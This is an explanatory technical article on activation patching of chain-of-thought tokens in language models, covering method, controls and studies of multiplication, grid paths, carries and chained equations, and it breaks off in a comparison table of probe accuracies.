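# Patching the Hidden States of Chain-of-Thought Tokens: Tests of Whether Written Intermediate Results Drive the Answer

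## What it means to patch the hidden state of a reasoning token

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace usually contains intermediate values, which are results on the way to the answer, such as a carry digit, a partial sum or the name of a person whose birthplace the question asks for. Writing a trace improves accuracy on hard problems, but that doesn't show whether the model uses any particular value in it. A model could write "B=5" and then compute its answer internally without using the 5.

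In activation patching, researchers take the vector that a model computes at a 5 in its written reasoning, overwrite it with the vector from a run in which the model wrote a 6, and check whether the answer changes to the one that a 6 would lead to.

### Layers, attention and the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and pass that vector through a stack of layers. The hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding. The vector at one position, as it moves up through the layers, is called the residual stream. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) uses "hidden state" only for the output of a complete layer and "activation" for any intermediate output, including that of a single component.

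Each layer adds two things to the vector. In the notation of Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, minus a rescaling step:

$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first addition comes from attention, which is the only way information moves between positions. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second addition comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and depends only on the position itself.

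Attention uses a key and a value for each token, which the model computes at every layer from the token's hidden state one layer down. As *PatchKV* (2026) sets out, the model multiplies that state by one fixed matrix to get the key and by another to get the value, then adjusts the key for the token's position in the text. To process a later token, the model compares a vector for that token with the keys of all earlier tokens to get a weight for each, then sums their values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache.

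After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Two routes from a written step to a later one

Suppose the model has just written the 5 in "B=5". That 5 can affect later tokens in two ways: as a token the model takes back in as input, and through the hidden states the model computes at its position. Attention brings information from the question into those states, so they can hold more than the digit, such as the fact that this 5 is the value of B or that A will turn out to be 6. The model can use all of that from the cache when it computes later tokens, though someone reading the trace wouldn't see it.

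The second route can carry far more information. Liu puts the limit for one sampled token at 15 to 17 bits, whereas a hidden state typically has 4,096 or more components.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. That is true in an ordinary run, but the second route can still do more than save computation, because recomputing the states behind the 5 takes every token before it as well. The same word has different states behind it after a different history, and the difference can matter. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model condenses stretches of its own reasoning into short summaries. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8% when the keys and values behind the summaries no longer drew on the original stretches. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) changed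 one activation just before a model named a number. The model still wrote 1 as the first digit but changed the second, so 17 became 15.

### The replacement

In an invented problem, a model is given A=1+B, B=2+3 and asked for A. It writes "B=5, A=6". The problems in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) have much the same form. A second invented problem, A=1+B, B=2+4, differs in one digit, and the model writes "B=6, A=7".

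| Run | Question | Written step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run, untouched | A=1+B, B=2+3 | B=5 | 6 |
| Source run | A=1+B, B=2+4 | B=6 | 7 |
| Receiving run, patched | A=1+B, B=2+3 | B=5, with the state from behind the source run's 6 | to be observed |

In the source run, researchers save the hidden state at the written 6 after some layer $L$. They then start the receiving run, and when the model reaches layer $L$ at the written 5 they overwrite what is there:

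$$h_{i,\,\text{receiving}}^{(L)} \leftarrow h_{j,\,\text{source}}^{(L)}$$

with $i$ the position of the 5 and $j$ the position of the 6. Nothing else changes by hand. The layers above $L$ process the new vector, the model fills the cache from the results, and every later token reads that cache.

Researchers used activation patching before they applied it to reasoning traces. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. If copying a component's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, that component matters for the answer. In a reasoning trace, by contrast, the patched token is one the model wrote itself, with a stated value, so researchers can work out in advance what the answer should become.

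### Three outcomes

If the patched run gives 7, the answer that B=6 implies, the result is a predicted flip. Damage alone would hardly ever produce that number, so a flip is much stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, count only predicted flips as evidence that a written step drives the answer.

Even so, a flip to 7 has two possible explanations. The model may have read a 6 from the patched state and added its own 1, or the source run may have already computed "A will be 7" by the time it wrote the 6, so that the patch carried over the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch at a given layer includes the results of everything computed below it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds that replacing a whole state helps locate something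 important but does not identify which feature of the state matters. A better choice of source run can distinguish the two explanations. If the state comes from A=3+B, B=2+4, where the source run's own answer is 9, then 7 means that the receiving run did the last addition itself, and 9 means that the patch carried over the source run's answer.

If the patched run instead gives 4, or stops producing numbers, the result is disruption. Either later computation used the state at that position, or the foreign vector simply interfered with it, and the output alone isn't enough to determine which. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a small fraction of patches made a two-layer model give an answer that matched neither run.

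The remaining outcome is that the answer stays at 6. It is tempting to conclude that the model ignores what it wrote, but several other things produce the same result:

- Later tokens may have read the 5 at a layer below the patch.
- The model may have redone 2+3 from the question, which is still in view.
- It may have settled on 6 before writing the trace, and stored that at some other token.
- The patch may have shifted the scores towards 7 without shifting them far enough.

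*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports failed attempts to steer carry digits by patching. It concludes only that a null result does not show that the information is absent from the network.

(The invented example has a flaw of its own. The digit moved in and the original answer are both 6, so a model that merely parroted the transplanted digit would seem not to have changed. In a real experiment one picks numbers that avoid this.)

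The last item on that list is a problem of measurement, and the usual remedy is the logit difference. Here it is the score of 7 minus the score of 6. Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that 0 stands for the run without the patch and 1 for the run that supplied the state:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{receiving}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{receiving}}}$$

Say the logit difference is −4 in the receiving run and +4 in the source run. A patched run at −1 still answers 6, though it has moved 3/8 of the way, while one at +1 has moved 5/8 of the way and answers 7. Counting answers would treat the first patch as having no effect and the second as having a complete effect. The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, because a patch that merely breaks the model lowers the score of the old answer and so raises the difference. The two scores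 are therefore worth checking separately.

### When the model has a second way to the answer

If the model can recompute 2+3 from the question, the written result is redundant, and what a patch reveals about this redundancy depends on the patch's direction. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two designs. Copying states from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying states from a damaged run into an intact one tests whether the states they replace are necessary for the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

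If the model can get B from either the written 5 or the question, damaging the hidden state of the 5 does not change the answer, because the question still supplies the value. This test therefore makes the written step look useless. But in a run where both sources are damaged, restoring only the hidden state of the 5 recovers the answer. If the model instead needs both the value 5 and the instruction to add 1, damaging either one breaks the answer, and when both are damaged, restoring only one does not recover it.

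Some networks contain backup components that become active only when another component fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a patching experiment would detect only the remaining 30%.

Patching one place at a time also leaves some explanations indistinguishable, even in principle. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) take two components joined by a simple linear connection and consider every polynomial up to the third degree that might link the pair to the output. Single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of that space undetermined, rising to 71.4% with five components. In this setup, single patches miss interactions, which are effects that appear only when two components depart from their usual relation to each other. Patching both at once can reveal these effects.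 On the networks the paper tested, single patches were always somewhat sensitive to interactions, but much less so than joint patches.

### Why the layer matters

Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state one layer down. A patch at layer $L$ therefore changes the keys and values in layers $L+1$ and above but leaves those in layers 1 to $L$ unchanged. In these lower layers, later tokens still attend to keys and values computed from the original 5. Huang and Liu checked this on saved data from a 36-layer model with layers numbered from 0. Their edit in layer 29 changed the cache only in layers 30 to 35.

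Suppose a 36-layer model retrieves the value of B at layer 10 when it processes the tokens after "A=". A patch at layer 8 changes the answer to 7. A patch at layer 20 leaves the answer at 6, because the model has already retrieved the original 5. The model uses the written value in both experiments, but anyone who patched only layer 20 would report that it doesn't.

Patching at the lowest layers has a different problem, which is that it is nearly the same as editing the text. After layer 0 the hidden state is just the embedding, so replacing it amounts to replacing the digit 5 with the digit 6. After another layer or two it still holds little more than that. If the answer flips, this shows that the model reads its own text, which a text edit would have shown more easily. For this reason, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane base their headline figure on a somewhat higher layer. Researchers usually sweep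 through the layers and report where the effect appears and where it disappears.

If only one layer is patched, the layers above it at the position of the 5 can still attend to the receiving run's question, where B is 2+3, and reintroduce the old value. Some experiments therefore replace the state across a range of layers or swap the cached keys and values directly.

### Patches, text edits and forced decoding

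The older way to test a trace is to edit its text, for example by changing "B=5" to "B=6", and let the model continue. This changes the token and therefore the hidden states at that position in every layer. It also visibly contradicts the question, which still gives B=2+3. The model might carry the 6 forward and answer 7, correct the error, or answer 6 without comment. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) collected about 21,000 continuations of altered traces and used a second language model to classify them by behaviour.

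A patch leaves the written 5 in place and changes only the hidden state at that token from layer $L$ up, so the text contains no wrong digit for the model to detect. Text edits and patches can therefore disagree without either method being faulty. A text edit measures how the model responds to a different written trace, including any checking it does, while a patch measures how later computation uses the hidden state at one position from layer $L$ up.

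With either intervention, researchers must choose how the text continues after the patch. In free continuation, the model writes the rest itself. Suppose its next line would have been "A=1+5". After a successful patch it may write "A=1+6" instead, and the 6 is then an ordinary part of the text. The final answer reflects both the patch and everything the model wrote because of it. In forced decoding, researchers feed the model a fixed text and record only what it would put in the answer slot. This keeps the wording identical across runs, but if the fixed text includes "A=1+5", the model gets an unpatched 5 right after the patched one. An unchanged answer is then very weak evidence about whether the model used the first 5, since it could have used the second.

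Forced decoding also makes the model continue from text it might never have written. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring the causal effect of a trace changes that effect.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers can also read hidden states without changing them. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover a value such as B from a hidden state. The logit lens needs no training and passes a middle layer's hidden state directly to the model's output step to show which tokens that state makes most likely. With either method, researchers might find a 5 at the written 5, or a 6 at a token before the trace begins.

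Such a finding shows that the value can be read from the hidden state, but not that any later layer uses it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a tool that lets non-experts try these methods, distinguish observing techniques, which show what a model represents, from intervening ones, which show what it uses. They add that the logit lens can also miss information the model relies on, since that information need not appear among the top tokens.

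A good design combines decoding with patching. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) first decodes an intermediate result from a model that works through a chain of facts, then patches that result and checks whether the later links and the final answer follow the new chain.

### Controls

Overwriting any part of a network can change its output, so a patching result needs something to stand against.

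For each patch of a written step, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also patch the same vector into a random stretch of the trace where no step is stated. If the answer flipped as often there, there would be nothing special about the step's position. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) build this comparison into their score by subtracting the effect at control positions from the effect at trace positions.

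Another control puts a random vector in the right place. The vector should at least have the same norm as the state it replaces, because an oversized vector would do damage by size alone. Even then, noise can disrupt the components that process information as well as remove the information itself. Zhang and Nanda studied attention components in GPT-2 small that find the right name in a sentence about two people. These components normally put 0.58 of their attention on that name. After the researchers added noise to the input, the attention split 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. When they instead swapped one real name for another, the components worked as usual and their attention followed the swap. A random vector therefore helps estimate how much harm a patch does merely by being foreign, but a large drop in accuracy under noise is poor evidence that the model needed the value.

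The most demanding comparison uses a real hidden state from the trace of a different question, which is as natural as the intended state but has the wrong content. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses both this control and random activations. If states from a different word problem help almost as much as states from the right one, most of the benefit can't come from the specific numbers in the trace. It may come from something general, such as a signal that a calculation is under way.

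Two simple checks help catch faulty code. Patching a run with its own states must change nothing, and patching after the model has written its answer must not change that answer. Researchers can also measure an upper limit on the effect to expect from a patch. In the example, they would patch the 3 in the question with a 4 and let the model write its whole trace again. If this yields a 7 in only four out of five cases, they should not expect a patch on the written 5 to do so more often.

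### Causal use and a faithful account

Patching can answer the fairly narrow question of whether, on a given family of prompts, the model computes its later steps and its answer using an intermediate value taken from the tokens where it wrote that value down. The question is restricted to a family of prompts because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching results hold for the prompts tested and don't establish how the model behaves on others.

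Evidence that the answer depends on the trace does not show that the trace is a complete and faithful account of how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who may add one word between wipes. That person depends entirely on what is on the board, but the board does not record what the person thought between wipes, and an outsider may misread its abbreviations.

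In their numerical example, a program computes the Catalan numbers, where each term depends on all the earlier ones, by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The program needs every earlier number to get to 42, but a reader can't tell from the list what the rule is. A variant of the program works out two terms at a time and writes down only the second. Changing one of its written numbers would change the later ones accordingly, so the trace would do well in a patching test even though half of the sequence is missing from it.

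The inference also fails in the other direction. A model might internally add 2 and 3, use the result to get 6, and only then write "B=5, A=6" as a correct report of those steps. Patching the 5 would change nothing, because the model had already computed the 6.

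## Multiplication and grid problems: written values that act like program variables

Long multiplication is a convenient test of whether a model uses its written working, because a short program can calculate the exact wrong product that follows from any wrong digit, such as a changed carry. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) used this to test the idea in their title, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. A program variable stores a value that later lines read, so overwriting it changes what those lines compute. If the tokens of a trace work like variables, overwriting any written result should change the later steps that use it.

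They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on traces that follow the school method of multiplication. For 3773×6821, the part that multiplies by 800 begins with "3×8=24, digit 4, carry 2" and "7×8=56, digit 8, carry 5". The digit 8 in the second line comes from 56+2=58, but the trace never shows the 58. The model has to get the 2 from somewhere, most obviously from the line above. After four such lines the trace gives the partial product, 3018400, and at the end it adds up the partial products.

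The other task uses a grid of numbers. The model must find the route from the top left to the bottom right that has the largest sum, moving only right or down. Here the trace lists the best sum for reaching each cell, which is the larger of the sums above it and to its left, plus the cell's own number:

$$S_{i,j} = \max(S_{i-1,j},\; S_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}$$

In one of the paper's 5×5 examples, the top two rows of the grid $W$ and of the trace $S$ are:

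$$W=\begin{pmatrix}15&5&59&62&22\\41&61&7&12&27\end{pmatrix}\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}15&20&79&141&163\\56&117&124&153&190\end{pmatrix}$$

The 117 in the second row is max(20, 56)+61. The last cell of the full trace holds the answer, 498.

### What the trace has to contain

When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly, its accuracy began to drop at 3×3-digit multiplication, and it failed completely on larger numbers. When they trained it to write a trace first, it was nearly always right. The results on grid problems followed the same pattern as the grids grew.

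Models of this size still struggle to multiply without a written trace. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models only the two numbers and an equals sign, without fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of 3×3-digit problems and Gemma-4-E2B solved 2.6%. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and for nearly every problem size accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. A small model can apparently estimate a product without a trace but can't reliably produce the exact digits, which the written carries supply.

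Zhu and colleagues' small model needs the written trace to multiply, but a large model can often do without one. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of 4×4-digit multiplications right when answering directly after ten example questions. The small model's need for the trace makes Zhu and colleagues' experiment easier to interpret, because a model that can't work out the product internally has no answer of its own to conflict with an altered trace.

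To find out which parts of the trace matter, the researchers removed every token that was neither a number nor a symbol. The line "7×8=56, digit 8, carry 5" became "7×8 8 5". New models trained on these shortened traces did as well as the old one, and sometimes better. But the researchers did not delete words from the old model's own traces, so that model might still have kept something useful in the hidden states at the word "carry".

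They then went further and packed each intermediate number into one special token. In place of an ordinary embedding, this token takes a vector $l$ of zeros and ones, with a block of ten entries for each decimal digit of the number $N$:

$$l_{10k+x} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lfloor N/10^k \rfloor \bmod 10 = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For multiplication the vector has 20 entries, ten for the result digit and ten for the carry. A step with digit 5 and carry 6 has a 1 at entries 5 and 16. For grids the vector has 50 entries, so the 498 above has a 1 at entries 8, 19 and 24, and at entries 30 and 40 for the two leading zeros. One added linear layer turns the vector into an input embedding, and another predicts the next vector from the model's final hidden state.

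On multiplication, accuracy was almost the same as with the full trace, and slightly higher on 5×5 digits. Only the digit-by-digit steps were stored in vectors, while the partial products and their sums stayed in ordinary digits. Accuracy fell by 9 points on 4×5 grids, where each vector has to hold a larger number.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that having the intermediate values matters more than their form. That seems right, but the researchers designed this code and trained the model to produce it, and anyone who knows the code can read it. The experiment changes the notation of the trace and gives no evidence that the model stores values in a form of its own, as it might at tokens with no readable content.

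### Overwriting one value

Even if a model needs training on intermediate values, it might not compute its answer from the ones it writes. To test this, Zhu and colleagues used traces that the trained models had written for 4×4-digit multiplications and 4×4 grids, and replaced one number in each trace with a random one. The new number had as many digits as the old one and, if it had more than one, the same first digit. They deleted everything after the replacement and let the model write the rest. They counted an intervention as successful if the output matched a simulation that started from the new number.

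In one case they changed the first carry in 8493×7 from 2 to 4:

| Step | Original trace | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3×7=21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 (edited) |
| 9×7=63 | 63+2=65: digit 5, carry 6 | 63+4=67: digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4×7=28 | 28+6=34: digit 4, carry 3 | 28+6=34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8×7=56 | 56+3=59: digit 9, carry 5 | 56+3=59: digit 9, carry 5 |
| Product | 59451 | 59471 |

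Only one later digit should change, because 65 and 67 both carry a 6. The model wrote 59471, which is a predicted flip. It used the 4 even though the edited line still contained 3×7=21 and the question was still in view, which gave it enough information to reject the 4.

Of 9,999 such interventions on multiplication, 7,383 succeeded, or 73.8%. The researchers sorted the 2,616 failures into five types:

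| Error | What happened | Count | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model skipped the written steps of an easy multiplication, usually by 0 or 1 | 1,291 | 49.4% |
| Addition | It added up the partial products wrongly | 767 | 29.3% |
| Reconstruction | It wrote a partial product that conflicted with the digits above it | 496 | 19.0% |
| Miscellaneous | Other errors | 56 | 2.1% |
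| Copy | It carried a partial product into the addition wrongly | 6 | 0.2% |

The 73.8% success rate combines edits of very different difficulty. Some changed a digit or a carry inside a step. Others changed a partial product in the list to be added, a running total, or the final result on the last line of the trace. The model only has to copy a number into the answer slot to pass on a change to that last line. Shortcut and reconstruction errors can hardly occur unless the edit changes a digit or a carry, so the success rate for those edits alone is probably below 73.8%.

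On grids the success rate was considerably higher, but part of the difference may come from the task. In the example, the replacement rule can change the 163 in the top right corner to anything from 100 to 199. The cell below it is then at most 199+27=226. The next cell down, in the third row, uses the larger sum of 342 to its left, so the answer stays at 498 regardless of the edit. If the comparison covers only the final answer, a model that ignored this edit would count as a success. In multiplication, an edit is far less likely to leave the answer unchanged.

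In all these interventions, Zhu and colleagues edited the text. They did not replace activations in the middle layers, as researchers later do with chained equations, so their results can't show at which layer the model reads a carry, or whether the state behind the original 2 also held something else, such as the digit 5 that came next.

The model had also been trained on this format, with about 90,000 traces for a problem size like 4×4. Every carry in those traces was correct, so reading a carry from the line above and recomputing it from the question would have worked equally well in training. Editing a carry makes the two strategies give different results, and the model mostly used the edited carry. But a model trained on one fixed layout is the most favourable case for the hypothesis, so this result is weak evidence about models that write their working in their own words.

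*Process or Result?* (2025) offers some evidence about those. It tested reasoning models on traces with tampered calculation results at the ends of the steps. The models tended to adopt the wrong result even though the trace still contained the correct steps that contradicted it, and sometimes did so after strongly favouring the right answer. This was also a text edit, and adopting a wrong result is a looser standard than matching a simulated program.

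### Where the comparison with a program breaks down

A computer always fetches the stored value when a line of a program refers to a variable, but the shortcut errors show that the model doesn't always do this. In one example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the steps for 7967×1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the partial product as 7967000. If the edited carry was the first one, a program would have reached 8057000. The model appears to have copied 7967 from the question and added three zeros.

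So one later step used the altered carry and another bypassed it. Whether the carry counts as used depends on which later step one looks at. An experiment that checked only the final product would have missed the changed digit.

The model probably takes shortcuts in most cases where the numbers allow them. Just under 18% of the digits in a random four-digit number are 0 or 1, so roughly that share of digit and carry edits would affect a multiplication by 0 or 1. Shortcut errors make up 12.9% of all interventions, including those that didn't change a digit or carry.

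However, the model almost never failed to copy a partial product into the addition, even though it had to find the number many lines back. The tokens are therefore very reliable as storage. Most failures happened where the model had to compute a value or could get it more easily from the question.

The other limit is how much work the model can do between one stored value and the next. A transformer produces each new token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so every operation between two written values must fit into that pass, whereas a line of a program can contain any amount of arithmetic.

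To test this, Zhu and colleagues took 5×5 grids in the packed format and merged neighbouring tokens in each row, which left a 3×3 trace. Getting from one token to the next now took up to three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. They then trained linear probes, one per layer, to predict each upcoming vector from the hidden state of the token before it. Merging made the probes much less accurate. Accuracy barely fell for values of one or two digits but dropped to nearly zero for larger values.

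The researchers' explanation is that small numbers are easier to compute, which leaves room for the extra operations. But the sums in a grid only grow, so small values occur only near the starting corner, where cells also have few possible routes leading to them. In the full trace of the example above, the only values below 100 are 15, 20, 79 and 56. The result fits a limit on computation between tokens, but it doesn't separate the effect of a number's size from that of its place in the grid.

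With or without merging, the probes recovered no complete vectors in the early layers, and their accuracy rose sharply around layer 20. The model seems to compute the next value late in the forward pass, so a state taken for patching from an earlier layer at that token may not contain the value yet.

### Carries in a general-purpose model

The results are much less tidy for a model without special training on a fixed format. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton studied how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, adds numbers of up to six digits. Its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The early version had learned from example responses, and the final version also went through training on preferred responses and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

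Dalton had both versions write out 100 additions of two- and four-digit numbers, then gave each version all the traces in full except for the final answer. On ten problems, the early version's trace ended in a wrong answer, although both versions solved the same problem when they answered directly. Given these ten traces, the early version repeated the wrong answer every time, while the final version repeated it seven times and recovered the right answer three times.

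These versions got 99% and 98% of the 100 problems right without a trace. Written working can evidently override an answer that a model could have produced by itself. When Dalton cut the traces off two thirds of the way through and asked for the answer immediately, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%. The replay can't show that the model calculates from the carries, because a finished trace may already display the wrong total and the model may just have copied it.

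Dalton also tried to change a carry inside the network. The aim was to change one digit of the answer as if the carry into its column had switched between 0 and 1, while leaving every other digit the same.

In one attempt, Dalton used linear probes to predict the incoming carry from the last token of the question. Their accuracy was 71% to 74%, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then shifted the hidden state along the probe's direction, far enough to look like the opposite carry. Compared with equally large shifts in random directions, this changed the odds of the predicted answer by less than half a percent on average.

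A carry might instead occupy many dimensions. Distributed alignment search tests for this by learning which part of a hidden state to swap between two problems so that the answer changes as intended. After training on 1,024 pairs, the method selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time for the early version and 12.5% for the final version.

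The remaining attempt was ordinary activation patching. Dalton replaced the states of the eight tokens just before the calculation of the target column, at layer 27 of 32, with states from a problem with the opposite carry. This never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs. The location may have been a poor choice, since Dalton picked it from 93 combinations of layer and number of tokens after trying them on only 16 problems. Layer 27 may also be too late if the model has already read the carry in an earlier layer.

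Another experiment in the same study suggests a different reason for the failures. Dalton stopped later tokens from attending to selected sentences of a trace, in all layers, while the model wrote the rest. Blocking the sentence that adds the carry did little more harm to the digit in that column than blocking a random sentence. Blocking it together with the earlier sentence that produces the carry did far more harm. The final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for a random pair of sentences.

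The damage also spread to other digits, and the model failed to finish more often, so the lost carry can't account for all of it. Still, the most likely interpretation is that Olmo's traces make a carry available in more than one place, so patching one leaves the old value intact in another. The traces in Zhu and colleagues' experiment state each carry only once, and the researchers deleted everything after the edit, so the model had no second written copy to use.

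## Chained equations: when each value is computed and which step is read

Olmo's written additions seem to make each carry available in more than one place, so a single carry is hard to patch. Short chains of equations are easier to study because every trace has the same layout and researchers know exactly where each value appears.

This work builds on an experiment with single sums. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", which it answered without writing out any reasoning. They saved the output of one attention or MLP component on one question, inserted it into a run with different numbers, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from one answer to the other. At the last token of the question, attention in layers 11 to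 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. They then paired questions with the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. The effects of attention peaked in the same layers, but those of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply. Attention therefore seems to bring the two numbers to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result.

GPT-J correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions with three numbers. A model can break such a question into single sums by writing out its steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues studied what happens inside a model as it does this in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), which they heavily revised and published as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026). The two versions differ on whether the model works out intermediate values before it starts writing.

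### Five levels of problem

Both versions use the same five kinds of problem:

| Level | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | One sum |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | Two sums, in the order in which the model can solve them |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | Two sums, but the first equation depends on the second |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | Level 3 plus a distractor, C, which the answer doesn't depend on |
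| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | Three sums, in reverse order |

The real problems use random letters and digits and include subtraction, but every value is a single digit. Three solved examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to lay out its trace. For the Level 3 question in the table, it writes:

| Equation | Role in the trace |
|---|---|
| A=1+B | Copies the first equation of the question |
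| B=2+3 | Copies the second equation |
| B=5 | States the sub-answer |
| A=1+B | Copies the equation for A again |
| A=1+5 | Puts the 5 into it |
| A=6 | Gives the final answer |

The sum 2+3 appears once in the question and once in the trace, and the trace contains the value 5 twice. Eight of the study's nine models got practically every Level 3 problem right, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, got 93%.

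### When each value becomes readable

For the published version, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable. Each probe learned from 10,000 problems to predict the variable's digit from the hidden state, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 others. They then looked for the earliest position $t$ at which the best layer $l$ gave more than 90% accuracy for a variable $v$:

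$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \mid \max_l \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v) > 0.9\,\}$$

Positions count from the start of the trace, so a negative $t^*$ means that the probes can already read the value while the model processes the question. On Level 3 this never happened, for either variable in any model. The best accuracy at any point before the trace was:

| Model | Final value (A) | Sub-answer (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 50.5% |
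| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.6% | 56.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 17.8% | 36.9% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 22.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Five models have exactly 17.8% for A, which is probably the score of a probe that always predicts the most common digit. In most of these models, then, a linear probe finds no sign of the final answer before the model starts writing.

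During the trace, probe accuracy for both variables rose to about 100%, except in Llama-3.2-3B, where it reached 93.2% and 95.4%. This is less informative than it looks, because a model about to write a 5 must already have computed it, and afterwards the 5 is in the text for the probe to read. The timing of the rise is more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes for B first passed 90% at the token just before the written 5, and in every model the probes for A passed 90% only in the last equation.

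A model may not use a correct value even when the probes can read it. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often detected the correct one a few tokens earlier.

The Level 4 distractor tests whether models compute values they don't need. In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy for C, the unneeded value, peaked at 43.7% before the trace and was at most 23.7% during it. The researchers suggest that the model may have an efficient way of skipping unnecessary values. It seems more likely that the model fully computes neither B nor C in advance than that it selects the one it needs. Before the trace, the probes did hardly better on B, which the model does need (47.7%), and in Qwen2.5-32B they did slightly better on C than on B (64.4% against 62.8%). Accuracy for C was also still 43.3% when the prompt contained 50 random examples, which no longer showed that the third equation was irrelevant.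 The large gap between B and C appears only during the trace, where the model writes B and never mentions C.

How much the model computes in advance also depends on how much it expects to write. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B examples with shorter traces, or with none:

| Format of the trace | Correct answers | A readable before the trace | B readable before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 100% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
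| "B=5, A=6" | 99.5% | 34.8% | 69.7% |
| "A=6" only | 77.8% | 40.8% | 69.1% |

So the model can usually do both sums without writing the sub-answer. The low figures for the full trace reflect what it does when the examples include written intermediate steps, not a limit on what it can compute early.

### Why the first version reached a different conclusion

The title of the first version contrasts two ways of producing a trace. In "think-to-talk", the model settles on a result and then writes an explanation for it, and in "talk-to-think" it works out the result as it writes. Kudo and colleagues originally concluded that models do both. The models appeared to solve every single-step sum while reading the question, including sums they didn't need, and to solve anything longer while writing the trace. According to the published version, the models work out nearly everything during the trace,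 including the single-step sums.

The reason is a large drop in the accuracy of the probes on the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were:

| Value | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, sub-answer B | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| Level 3, final value A | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| Level 4, distractor C | 99.1% | 43.7% |

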